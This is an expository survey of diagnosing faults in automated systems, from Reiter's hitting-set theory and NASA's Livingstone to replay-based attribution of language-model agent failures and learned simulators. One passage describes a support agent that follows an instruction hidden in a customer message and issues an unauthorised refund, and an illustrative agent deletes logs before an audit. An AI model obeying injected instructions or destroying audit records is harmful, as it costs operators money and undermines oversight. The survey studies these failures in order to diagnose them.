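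Bensalem and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for language-model agents. One layer of their design would examine the agent's plan, another would check whether the agent is certified for its current surroundings, and a third would supervise its movements. For example, a care robot would skip a room closed for a medical procedure and slow down in a dim corridor. If each layer works with probability 0.99, all three work with probability at least 0.97, even if their failures are linked. Estimating those probabilities for a real agent remains an open problem.

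A strict check of the assumptions can also make a guarantee useless. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), researchers planned to use a shield only while the simulated car moved as their mathematical model predicted. The car deviated from the model so often that this condition would have switched the shield off in most situations. They relaxed the condition to require only that the car be in a state the model counts as safe. This kept the shield on, but it no longer checked whether the car moved as the proof assumes.

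## Diagnosing a fault by reasoning back from its symptoms

A monitor that compares a car's movements with a mathematical model can detect a mismatch, but not whether a brake, a sensor or the road caused it. Finding the cause requires retrodiction, which means inferring past events or hidden states from current observations. The agent uses its model to work out what it should have observed if everything had worked, compares that with what it did observe, and looks for the assumptions it must drop to remove the contradiction.

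*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) contrasts this method with diagnosis from experience. MYCIN, an early medical program, used the latter, relying on experts' rules of thumb about which symptoms go with which diseases. Such rules help little with a new machine or a combination of faults that nobody has seen before. Reiter's method needs only a description of how the machine is built and how each part behaves when it works.

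### Reiter's theory

The theory starts from three things:

- **Components:** a finite list of the parts that might be faulty.
- **System description:** logical sentences that state how each part behaves unless it is abnormal, and how the parts connect.
- **Observations:** what someone has measured.

If the observations contradict the assumption that every component is normal, at least one component is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components for which assuming that these are abnormal, and all the others normal, removes the contradiction. "Minimal" means that no smaller set within it would also remove the contradiction, so one diagnosis can contain two components while another contains only one.

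To avoid testing every possible set, Reiter uses conflict sets, which are groups of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. A diagnosis must include at least one member of every conflict set, or a contradiction would remain. A set with this property is called a hitting set, and Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. Researchers still use these definitions, for example in *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022), a paper on diagnosis algorithms.

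### Three multipliers and two adders

The standard example is a circuit with inputs A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

| Part | What it computes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier M1 | X = A × C | 6 |
| Multiplier M2 | Y = B × D | 6 |
| Multiplier M3 | Z = C × E | 6 |
| Adder A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| Adder A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

The measured outputs are F = 10 and G = 12. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, F would be 12, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict set.

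The second conflict set is harder to see because it depends on the output that looks right. Suppose M3 and A2 work. Then Z is 6, and since G is 12, Y must also be 6. If M1 and A1 work too, X is 6 and F should be 12, but it is 10. So {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a conflict set. The step from G back to Y is a small retrodiction. It requires knowing how the adder works, because the adder only calculates its output from its inputs.

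M1 and A1 each belong to both conflict sets, so either could be the only fault. M2 belongs only to the first, so it needs a partner from the second. This gives four minimal diagnoses:

- {M1}: M1 outputs 4 instead of 6.
- {A1}: A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10.
- {M2, M3}: M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8, and the two errors cancel out in G.
- {M2, A2}: M2 outputs 4, and A2's result is 2 too high.

The five components can be working or faulty in 32 combinations, 27 of which fit the measurements. Adding another fault to a diagnosis never creates a contradiction here, so the four minimal diagnoses summarise all 27.

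The theory does not require an explanation of how a part failed. For example, the description allows a broken A1 to output 10 but does not predict that it will. The method can therefore find a part that failed in a way nobody foresaw, but it also allows physically unlikely faults. Designers can add a list of fault types, such as Reiter's rule that a faulty resistor is normally either open or shorted. The agent can then rule out a part if none of its fault types fits the symptoms, though it may rule out a broken part if the list is incomplete.

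### Choosing the next measurement

de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, developed similar ideas independently and built them into a program, the General Diagnostic Engine. It also uses probabilities to rank the candidates and to decide what to measure next. In their demonstration, each part fails independently with probability 0.01. After each measurement, the engine removes the candidates that predicted a different value and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

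It measures the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of the candidates' probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is high when many candidates are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. For each point it could measure, the engine calculates the expected entropy after the measurement and chooses the point where it is lowest.

Once F and G are known, the probability that only A1 is faulty is 0.478, and the probability that only M1 is faulty is the same. Measuring Y would reveal little, because Y should be 6 in either case. The engine therefore chooses to measure X, which should be 6 if A1 is faulty and 4 if M1 is.

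For the demonstration, de Kleer and Williams chose an unlikely fault in which M2's output was 2 too low and A2's was 2 too high, so the errors cancelled out in G.

| Measurement | Most probable candidates afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | No fault: 0.951 |
| F = 10 | A1, M1 or M2 alone: 0.323 each |
| G = 12 | A1 or M1 alone: 0.478 each |
| X = 6 | A1 alone: 0.942 |
| Y = 4 | M2 with A2, or M2 with M3: about 0.49 each |
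| Z = 6 | M2 with A2: 0.970 |

After the third measurement, the engine gave a probability of 0.942 to a fault in A1, an adder that was working correctly, and less than 0.01 to the pair of components that had actually failed. de Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when one candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a mistake would be serious. An engineer using a threshold of 0.9 would have replaced A1 needlessly. The calculation was still reasonable, because single faults are so much more common than double ones that a fault in A1 would usually be the correct diagnosis given these readings.

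The engine also assumes that a measured value stays the same, which rules out parts that fail only now and then.

### Livingstone aboard Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control part of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. One module made plans, another, the executive, carried them out, and a third, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe how the last two worked together:

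1. The executive sends a command, for instance to switch on the camera.
2. Livingstone receives a copy of the command and predicts the spacecraft's next state and sensor readings. The switch sensor and the current sensor should both indicate that the camera is on.
3. If the readings differ from the prediction, Livingstone uses its model to find the most likely component failures that would account for them.
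4. The executive asks for a repair. Livingstone uses the same model to find the least costly state that would meet the need and that the spacecraft can reach, and returns the first action towards it.

If every repair failed, the executive would put the spacecraft on standby while the planner made a new plan.

The team tested the system with four simulated failures, which JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes.

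| Simulated failure | Remote Agent's response |
|---|---|
| Camera stuck on | Made a new plan that allowed for the camera's use of power |
| Electronics unit failed | Reactivated the unit |
| Sensor failed | Identified the sensor, rather than the device it measured, as faulty |
| Thruster stuck off | Switched to another set of thrusters |

JPL judged all four responses correct. But the engineers had chosen these failures, and before the flight they had tested Livingstone on hundreds of the most likely faults. The flight mainly showed that model-based diagnosis could run on a real spacecraft with a 20 MHz processor. Livingstone and the executive together used about a fifth of the processor's capacity.

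Two unplanned problems were more revealing. On 18 May, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine because two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other. This timing error had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. JPL's announcement quotes a developer who credited Remote Agent with listing possible reasons for the bug. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999), the engineering account, describes a larger role for the engineers. They used low-level commands to get more information from the executive, stopped the experiment, and had found the cause by late that afternoon.

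The second problem came three days later, when a message carrying a sensor value was lost on its way to Remote Agent. Livingstone's estimate of the ion engine's state then no longer matched the true one. This did no harm, and the team met all its test objectives. Both problems arose in software, whereas Livingstone's models described the spacecraft's components. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports that NASA later tested a more powerful version of Livingstone on simulated faults aboard the Earth Observing-1 satellite.

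### Explaining a surprise in order to plan better

An agent's plan can fail because of something the agent could not see, even when nothing is broken. In May 2005, the Mars rover Opportunity moved less than its operators expected while crossing a dune. They could not fully observe the ground around it, but they inferred that it was stuck in loose soil and planned its escape accordingly. In *DISCOVERHISTORY*, Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk (2012) built DHAgent, an agent that reasons this way.

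DHAgent begins by assuming that every hidden fact is false, so a simulated rover expects no sand and no pits. Its model treats events as deterministic, which means that an event happens as soon as its conditions hold. All the uncertainty is therefore in the hidden facts, much as a structural causal model keeps it in background variables. When an observation contradicts the agent's account of what has happened so far, the agent can repair the account in three ways:

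- Add an event that it did not observe.
- Remove an event that it had assumed, and identify a condition that must have failed.
- Assume that a hidden fact was different from the start.

Suppose the rover tries to drive east but observes that it hasn't moved. DHAgent can remove the predicted move from its account of what happened, but it must then explain why the move failed. One condition for moving is that there is no pit at the rover's location. The agent can't observe pits, so it may assume that one was there all along. Its next plan can include digging the rover out, which uses a lot of energy.

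Many histories might fit the observations, so DHAgent looks first for those that need the fewest changes. In the experiments, it considered at most seven changes. An explanation with few changes is not always the most probable, because two common events can together be more likely than a single rare one. If later observations contradict the chosen explanation, the agent can revise it.

Molineaux and colleagues compared DHAgent with a version that also replanned after every surprise but did not try to explain it. Each version attempted 25 random problems in each of two simulated settings. In the first, three rovers had to cross a grid with hidden sand, wind and pits. In the second, three satellites had to take eight pictures despite hidden causes of damage, fuel leaks and motor trouble.

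| Setting | Goals achieved without explanation | Goals achieved with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 65.3% | 78.7% |
| Satellites | 52.5% | 76.0% |

These percentages correspond to 10 more goals out of 75 for the rovers and 47 more out of 200 for the satellites. When hidden obstacles were three times as common, DHAgent's rovers achieved their goals 50 percent more often than the others. Without obstacles, both versions achieved every goal.

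Both versions replanned after a surprise, so the comparison measures only the benefit of explaining the surprise. But DHAgent's designers had given it an accurate description of every event that could occur. If no explanation fits, the agent discards its history and starts again from the latest observation. So a rover caught in a kind of trap missing from its model would also lose what it had worked out about the pits.

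### Diagnosing the agent's own reasoning

The deadlock aboard Deep Space 1 was a fault in the agent's own program, so Remote Agent would have needed a model of that program to diagnose it. Such diagnosis is a form of model-based introspection. In the 1990s, Michael Cox and Ashwin Ram built an early example, a story-reading program called Meta-AQUA that recorded how it reached its expectations. When a story contradicted an expectation, the program compared this record with stored patterns of reasoning failure, such as missing background knowledge, and used the matching pattern to help choose what to learn.

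Raja and Goel's *Introspective Self-Explanation in Analytical Agents* proposes a similar design for STAB, a program that looks for criminal plots in news reports. If someone has broken a shop window, STAB considers both robbery and vandalism. Its robbery pattern predicts that money will be missing, so a report of stolen money leads it to drop vandalism. A second component, Meta-STAB, would hold a model of STAB's tasks, the methods it uses for them and the knowledge each method needs, and would record every run in those terms. If STAB overlooked a robbery, the record could show whether it had no pattern for robbery or had failed to match the pattern to the reports.

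Raja and Goel want explanations at several levels of detail because of a problem with MYCIN. Developers added a teaching program that explained MYCIN's decisions to medical students, but the long chains of rules were too detailed to be useful. Raja and Goel present Meta-STAB as a plan and report no tests of it. Both designs also rely on reasoning steps that a programmer can name in advance. A neural network has no such list of steps, which is one reason engineers often diagnose language-model agents by rerunning the failure instead.

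### Too many faults, and faults outside the model

A system with n components has 2ⁿ possible sets of faulty components, which is 32 sets for five components, about a billion for 30, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Considering only minimal diagnoses often helps, but Siddiqi and Huang point out that their number can also grow exponentially. For example, if 20 separate pairs of components each contain at least one fault, there are 2²⁰ minimal diagnoses, or about a million.

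Conflict sets do not remove this difficulty. *A Final Determination of the Complexity of Current Formulations of Model-Based Diagnosis* shows that, in the worst case, Reiter's method replaces one exponential problem with two, solved one after the other. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, as are many other forms of abduction. A method that solved every case quickly would also provide fast solutions to a large class of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing, for which no fast general method is known. If the system description uses full first-order logic, no program can decide in every case whether a set of assumptions is consistent.

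In practice, programs look for the most probable faults first and stop at a set limit. With 300 components and at most two faults, there are only 45,151 sets to consider. However, the true fault may lie beyond the limit. If the engine had considered only single faults in the circuit, measuring X would have left A1 as the only candidate, and measuring Y would have ruled out A1 as well. Only then would the engineer have known that the limit was too strict.

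More computing power does not help if the fault is missing from the model. Suppose that M1 correctly outputs 6, but a damaged wire delivers 4 to A1. In the system description, both ends of the wire always have the same value. An engineer who measures X at M1's end finds 6, replaces A1, and still gets F = 10. Measuring both ends gives 6 and 4, which contradicts the description itself, and Reiter proves that in such a case there is no diagnosis. The engineer then knows that the model is wrong, but not where. To make the wire a possible diagnosis, the designer has to list it as a component, and every component added doubles the number of possible fault sets.

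## Diagnosing an agent's failure by running it again

A language-model agent usually leaves a log of its messages, tool calls and results, which an engineer can read to identify the step that may have caused a failure. The engineer can test this diagnosis by changing that step and running the same agent again. If the agent succeeds more often than it would have without the change, the diagnosis has some support.

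### Reading the log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for diagnosing failures from the log alone. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of several cooperating language-model agents. The paper defines a decisive error counterfactually, as a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several such steps, the earliest counts. Three experts labelled these errors by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems. The work took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the labels.

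Language models did badly at the same task. In the original tests, mostly with GPT-4o, the best average results were 53.5 percent for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the models almost never found the step. Later systems do better. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists published step accuracies of up to 51.6 percent on the benchmark's automatically generated systems and 29.3 percent on its hand-built one.

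All these scores measure agreement with a label, and it may be possible to guess the label without understanding the failure. Naagarajan and Streif tried a rule that always blames the last step. On three sets of failed customer-service runs, it was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time, more often than any other method they tested. In most of those runs, the agent had given up and handed the customer to a human while it could still have reached the goal. No single step had made the goal unreachable, so by convention the label marked the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end. When they checked 596 failures of one agent by replay, only 66 contained a step after which the task could no longer be completed. On failures with such a step, blaming the last step worked little better than guessing.

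The shortcut is right only 12 percent of the time on Who&When's hand-built system, where several published methods clearly beat every simple rule based on position. Even there, a good diagnosis can be marked wrong because it doesn't match the label. In TRAIL, another benchmark, 81 percent of the runs contain more than one marked error, so the step labeled "decisive" is often one of several that could have been chosen.

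### Choosing again at one step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a customer message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moved the money, but the mistake was the decision one step earlier.

To find such steps, Shah treats the run as a structural causal model in which each action depends on chance and on everything the agent has seen so far. The program picks a step, leaves all earlier steps unchanged, and has the same model choose its action again. The agent then continues to the end. Repeating this many times gives a probability of failure, with a confidence interval, which can be compared with the original failure. The program can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or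 switch to another model.

When the agent chooses again at one step, it also chooses again at every later step, which can make a harmless step appear to have caused the failure. Suppose the disk agent lists the files, decides to delete the logs and then runs the command. Suppose also that the audit fails only if the logs are gone, and that the agent decides to delete them 30 percent of the time.

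| Step where the agent chooses again | Probability of failure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| List the files | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Decide to delete | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Run the command | 1 | 0 |

Listing the files seems to matter as much as the decision to delete only because the agent decides again afterwards. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the last step at which choosing again still clearly lowers the probability of failure, and calls that step the point of commitment. In this example, it is the decision to delete.

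This rule finds the last chance to avoid the failure, which may come after the step that caused the problem. If the agent sometimes restored deleted logs from a backup before the audit, the rule would identify the later step where the agent failed to restore them.

The method also does not produce a full counterfactual in Pearl's sense, which requires abduction, action and prediction. This is because it resamples later chance events instead of inferring the original ones and keeping them fixed. Shah leaves that refinement for later because random numbers are hard to match between two conversations that have diverged.

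### Faults that combine

In one of Shah's test cases, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 percent of the time. If the agent chooses again at only the later step after a failed run, the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.3, a reduction of 0.7. If it chooses again from the earlier step, both choices are new and the probability falls to 0.09, a reduction of 0.91. The two reductions add up to 1.61, which is more than the 0.91 that new choices at both steps can remove.

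The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, divides the 0.91 between the steps. It asks how much the probability of failure rises when a step is held at its original, faulty choice. For either step, the rise is from 0.09 to 0.3 if the other step is free, and from 0.3 to 1 if the other is already held. The step's share is the average:

½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third step that did not contribute to the failure. These were artificial cases with known answers, and the paper reports no comparable test on real failures.

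An engineer cannot tell from equal Shapley values how many errors to correct. Suppose two agents each send a wrong message. If the task fails only when both messages are wrong, correcting either one is enough, but if a single wrong message makes it fail, the engineer must correct both. The Shapley value assigns each message half the blame in both cases.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, look instead for every minimal repair. A repair is a set of messages that makes the run succeed when corrected, and it is minimal if correcting only some of them would not be enough. These repairs resemble Reiter's minimal diagnoses, but the method finds them by replaying the run instead of using conflict sets. It starts from a graph of which messages influenced which, and discards those that could not have affected the result. It then replays the run with each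 remaining message corrected. Finally, it tries correcting pairs of messages from different agents, where neither message influenced the other and both fed into a later step.

On 90 simulated failures, this search found all the minimal repairs with an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for testing every message and every pair. Correcting one message at a time missed every case that needed two corrections. But the search depends heavily on the graph. When Li and colleagues hid a tenth of its links, the share of cases with a complete answer fell from 100 to about 55 percent. The search also leaves out pairs in which one faulty message influenced the other, which seem likely to be common in long runs. And it needs a correct version of each message in advance, which an engineer facing a new failure seldom has.

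### ReplayRCA

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to score the models that make diagnoses. A model reads the whole of a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The test then has four stages:

1. The program rebuilds the situation before that step by repeating the recorded actions, and checks that every result matches the recording byte for byte.
2. It executes the replacement action and shows the result to the agent that failed.
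3. That agent continues on its own. The program repeats this five times.
4. As a placebo, the program does the same five times with the agent's original action.

The score is called causal repair:

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The placebo is needed because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps with the original action, the agents succeeded 27.7 percent of the time, so without a placebo, a diagnosis that changed nothing could have scored nearly 28 points. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) raises the same problem with rerunning a whole task, since the new run may succeed by taking a different course in which the original fault never arises.

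The runs take place in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents read policies, pay compensation and handle product recalls. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. In each case, the agent had failed at least two of three attempts at the task, and it succeeded at most once in five when restarted at its first irreversible action. The program removes or shortens free text in the replacement action so that the diagnosing model can't use it to give the agent instructions.

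In one 44-step run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The automatic check found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email. The 13 models proposed the following repairs:

| Proposed repair | Models | Success with repair | Success with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
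| Step 34: look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: change a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Changing the refund made things worse. The check had found nothing wrong with the refunds, so the model had apparently replaced a correct amount with a wrong one. A reader of the log might have found that diagnosis as plausible as the others.

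Across all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. On five of the failures, no model succeeded.

The order of the models between those two scores means little. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Canale and Soulis split the failures into random halves and ranked the models on each, the two rankings correlated at only 0.47 on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4 when allowed to reason for longer, which would have put it fourth instead of last, and the other Claude models also ran below their highest setting. Gemini 3.8 Flash used up its output limit on seven failures and scored zero on them. It would have come first if only its valid answers were counted. One agent produced 41 of the 62 failures, so a different mix of agents might also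 change the order. Canale and Soulis offer the benchmark as a method, not a leaderboard.

Their test of the last-step shortcut is more informative because it compares a model with itself. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last. Always blaming the last step therefore lowers the score considerably under replay. The score is still positive because some runs lack only a final action, such as sending an email, which the model was free to supply.

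### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also had models supervise the same runs as if they were live. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor was given the run so far and could allow the action or replace it. It could intervene only once, and it was not told whether the run would fail. The 62 failures were mixed with 25 successful runs.

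Four models did both jobs on the same 62 failures. The differences in the table come from unrounded scores.

| Model | Causal repair afterwards | Causal repair live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

Only the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol is statistically significant. The model recognized the failures, intervening in all 62 failing runs and only 3 of the 25 successful ones, but it used its one intervention poorly. In 81 percent of the failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors. It also tended to act early. In 40 percent of the runs, it intervened before the step that it blamed for the failure when shown the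 whole log. An agent that reads the right policy early can still misapply it later, when the supervisor has no intervention left.

Across all 87 runs, with a penalty of 5 points per intervention, the best supervisors were Gemini 3.8 Flash at +29.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, at +27.5. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked last of five at +18.1. An operator who chose a supervisor for the quality of its diagnoses could therefore choose a poor one. How often this would happen is unclear, because only one of the four models showed a definite gap.

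### A proposed reporting standard

Explanations drawn from finished logs can be wrong even when the counts behind them are right. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found that 84.9 percent of the successful attacks in a set of attacks on agents had arrived through the responses of online services. This figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design, because 84.6 percent of the test tasks the researchers could classify delivered the attack that way. It is therefore weak evidence that service responses are especially dangerous.

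They propose that anyone who blames a failure on something in the agent's history should restore the run, change only that part of the history, and let the same agent continue. The alternative is to use a method that others have already checked against such reruns. Suppose the disk agent deleted the logs, and an engineer blames an earlier note in which the agent wrongly recorded that the audit was cancelled. Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four kinds of change, which in this case would be:

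- to correct the note (a "healed history")
- to keep its wording but attribute it to the owner (a "provenance swap")
- to replace it with neutral text of the same length (a "placebo")
- to insert it into a run that did not contain it (a "counterfactual injection")

The engineer has to restart the run from a point before the deletion. Otherwise the audit would still be due in the corrected history, but the logs would already be gone from the disk.

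The standard would also require a "replay certificate", a measurement of how closely a restored run follows the original when nobody has changed anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show the need for this with a scripted agent whose tools failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies of each state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved state omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy restarted the sequence while the original was already partway through. Once they saved the position too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

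An engineer who only compared the copies with one another, or only checked the final result, would have missed this error. The final result never changed because the script retried each tool until it worked, so the experiment does not show how far such errors would distort the diagnosis of a real agent.

Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one such model and got different answers in all four comparisons, while a model on a system they controlled gave the same answer 34 times out of 34. When exact replay fails, they call for running many continuations and comparing how often each outcome occurs. ReplayRCA already does part of this, with its repeated continuations and placebo. Its task is easier because its simulated shop has no random tool failures.

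### Repairs, causes and lost worlds

A repair can work without correcting the original mistake. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy would repair the run, and so would entering the right amount. Both diagnoses get the full score if the agent then succeeds. Either is enough for an operator who wants this customer paid correctly, but a developer who wants to prevent future wrong refunds needs to know about the unread policy, and causal repair gives no reason to prefer that diagnosis.

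A step may still be at fault even if correcting it doesn't repair the run, because the agent may make a second mistake later or the run may contain several faults that no single action can fix. Canale and Soulis think this explains some of the five failures that no model repaired.

Chance is a greater problem for someone explaining one failure than for a benchmark that averages over 62. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time with or without a proposed repair. With five continuations that include the repair and five that don't, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about 32 percentage points, so a worthless repair will often appear to help. Reducing the error to 10 points takes 50 continuations of each kind.

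Replay also requires restoring the agent's environment to its earlier state. An engineer who wants to repeat a run cannot recall an email that a customer has already read, or have a bank reverse a payment. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that agents' actions can have side effects on outside services, and that current testing tools give developers little help in replaying failures. Shah excludes real tools with side effects. Recording the services' replies solves only part of the problem, because the changed agent may send a new request, for which no reply was recorded.

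### Asking a simulator instead

A simulator can stand in for real events that nobody can rerun. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system that explains the behaviour of simulated self-driving cars. When a user asks a question, such as why a car changed lanes, a language model queries the driving simulator for up to ten rounds. The model can add or remove a vehicle, make a vehicle act differently from a given moment, or check what a vehicle was doing at a certain time.

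In one scene, a car moves left after another cuts in ahead of it and slows down to turn. The language model removes the other car, and in the new simulation the first car stays in its lane. The model then puts the other car back and forces the first car to stay in its lane, which makes the first car's journey slower and less safe. The model uses these results to explain that the car changed lanes to avoid being held up. When GPT-4.1 explained the same scene without the simulator, it wrongly suggested that the other car had created space by moving ahead.

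Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenes with five language models. They used another model, Claude 3.5, to compare each explanation with an expert's and rate its correctness from 1 to 5. They also had it predict the car's goal and next action from each explanation. Each cell gives the result without the simulator, then with it.

| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
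|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS, which produced a new explanation after each round. The table uses the one that the judge had rated highest for correctness and general quality. There was no such selection for the models without the simulator. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so a rise from 59 to 73 percent would be three more correct predictions. For three of the five models, the judge became worse at predicting the next action. No people rated the explanations.

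AXIS did well on ordinary driving scenes but struggled when a driver behaved irrationally or a vehicle was hidden from view. The language models seemed to assume that everyone on the road obeys the rules, and they never queried the simulator about what would happen if someone did not.

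## How prediction errors grow and how rare harms escape simulation

AXIS can explain a lane change only if its driving simulator models the traffic accurately. An agent that predicts the effects of its actions also depends on an accurate model, and it often has to act before it can check the prediction. How far it can trust a simulation depends on the length of the rollout, how rare the harm is, and what the agent does with the result.

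### Small errors over a long rollout

If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.98 and its errors are independent, the probability that the whole rollout is correct is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, after 20 steps and 36 percent after 50. To get all 50 steps right 90 percent of the time, the model would need to be 99.8 percent accurate per step.

For quantities such as position, the size of the error matters more than whether there is one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how fast it can grow. If each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the model multiplies any existing error by at most L at each step, the error after H steps is at most

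ε × (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

With ε = 1 cm and L = 1.1, this is 57 cm after 20 steps and 11.6 metres after 50. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 10 cm. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), the error of a model called MoSim started fairly low but grew exponentially with the horizon, while errors in a task with a spinning object fell, probably because the object came to rest.

### How faithful learned simulators are

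In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much such errors matter in text world models. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tens of thousands of recorded runs from each of four text environments. Seven agents then attempted tasks inside the trained model's simulation, and the researchers replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment.

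| Environment | Next state exactly right | Success in the real environment | Success of replayed actions | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

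Multiplying per-step accuracies gives too pessimistic an estimate here. At 79 percent accuracy per step, only 9 percent of ten-step shopping rollouts would be entirely correct, yet actions chosen in the simulator worked two thirds as often as actions chosen in the real shop. Many errors did not affect the task, and some in TextWorld were only different wordings of the same state. But the ratio measures task success, so it can hide errors that matter for safety. A simulator that failed to predict the deletion of a backup could still score 1.0 if no task needed the backup.

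The simulator was less reliable for agents that behaved unlike those in its training data. When Li and colleagues trained it only on runs from GPT-4o, its consistency ratio in SciWorld was 0.49 for a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini. Training it on the same number of runs from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. This is a problem for what-if simulation because an agent most needs accurate predictions for bad actions, which are rare in the records of competent agents.

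A language model without such training can do much worse. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, prompted one to simulate ALFWorld. The agent succeeded at 97 percent of tasks in this simulation, but its actions succeeded at only 3 percent when replayed in the real game. In one run, the agent used a "put" command that the game does not accept. The simulator reported that the object was in place and stayed consistent with that mistake afterwards. Most ALFWorld tasks involve putting an object somewhere, so this one misunderstanding may account for much of the gap. It is also risky to assume that prediction errors are independent, because a model with one wrong rule makes the same error every time it applies that rule.

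Long and colleagues then gave the simulator a record of the current state and a reference book compiled from past runs. Success was 88 percent in simulation and 85 percent on replay. In SciWorld, a larger gap remained, with 87.5 percent in simulation and 60 percent on replay.

Convincing output is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *GUI-CC*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models generate mobile phone screens, using each predicted screen as the start of the next step. The top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 99.6 out of 100 for producing usable screens but only 16.4 for allowing a real sequence of actions to progress. Some rollouts drifted into the wrong app or lost information the user had saved.

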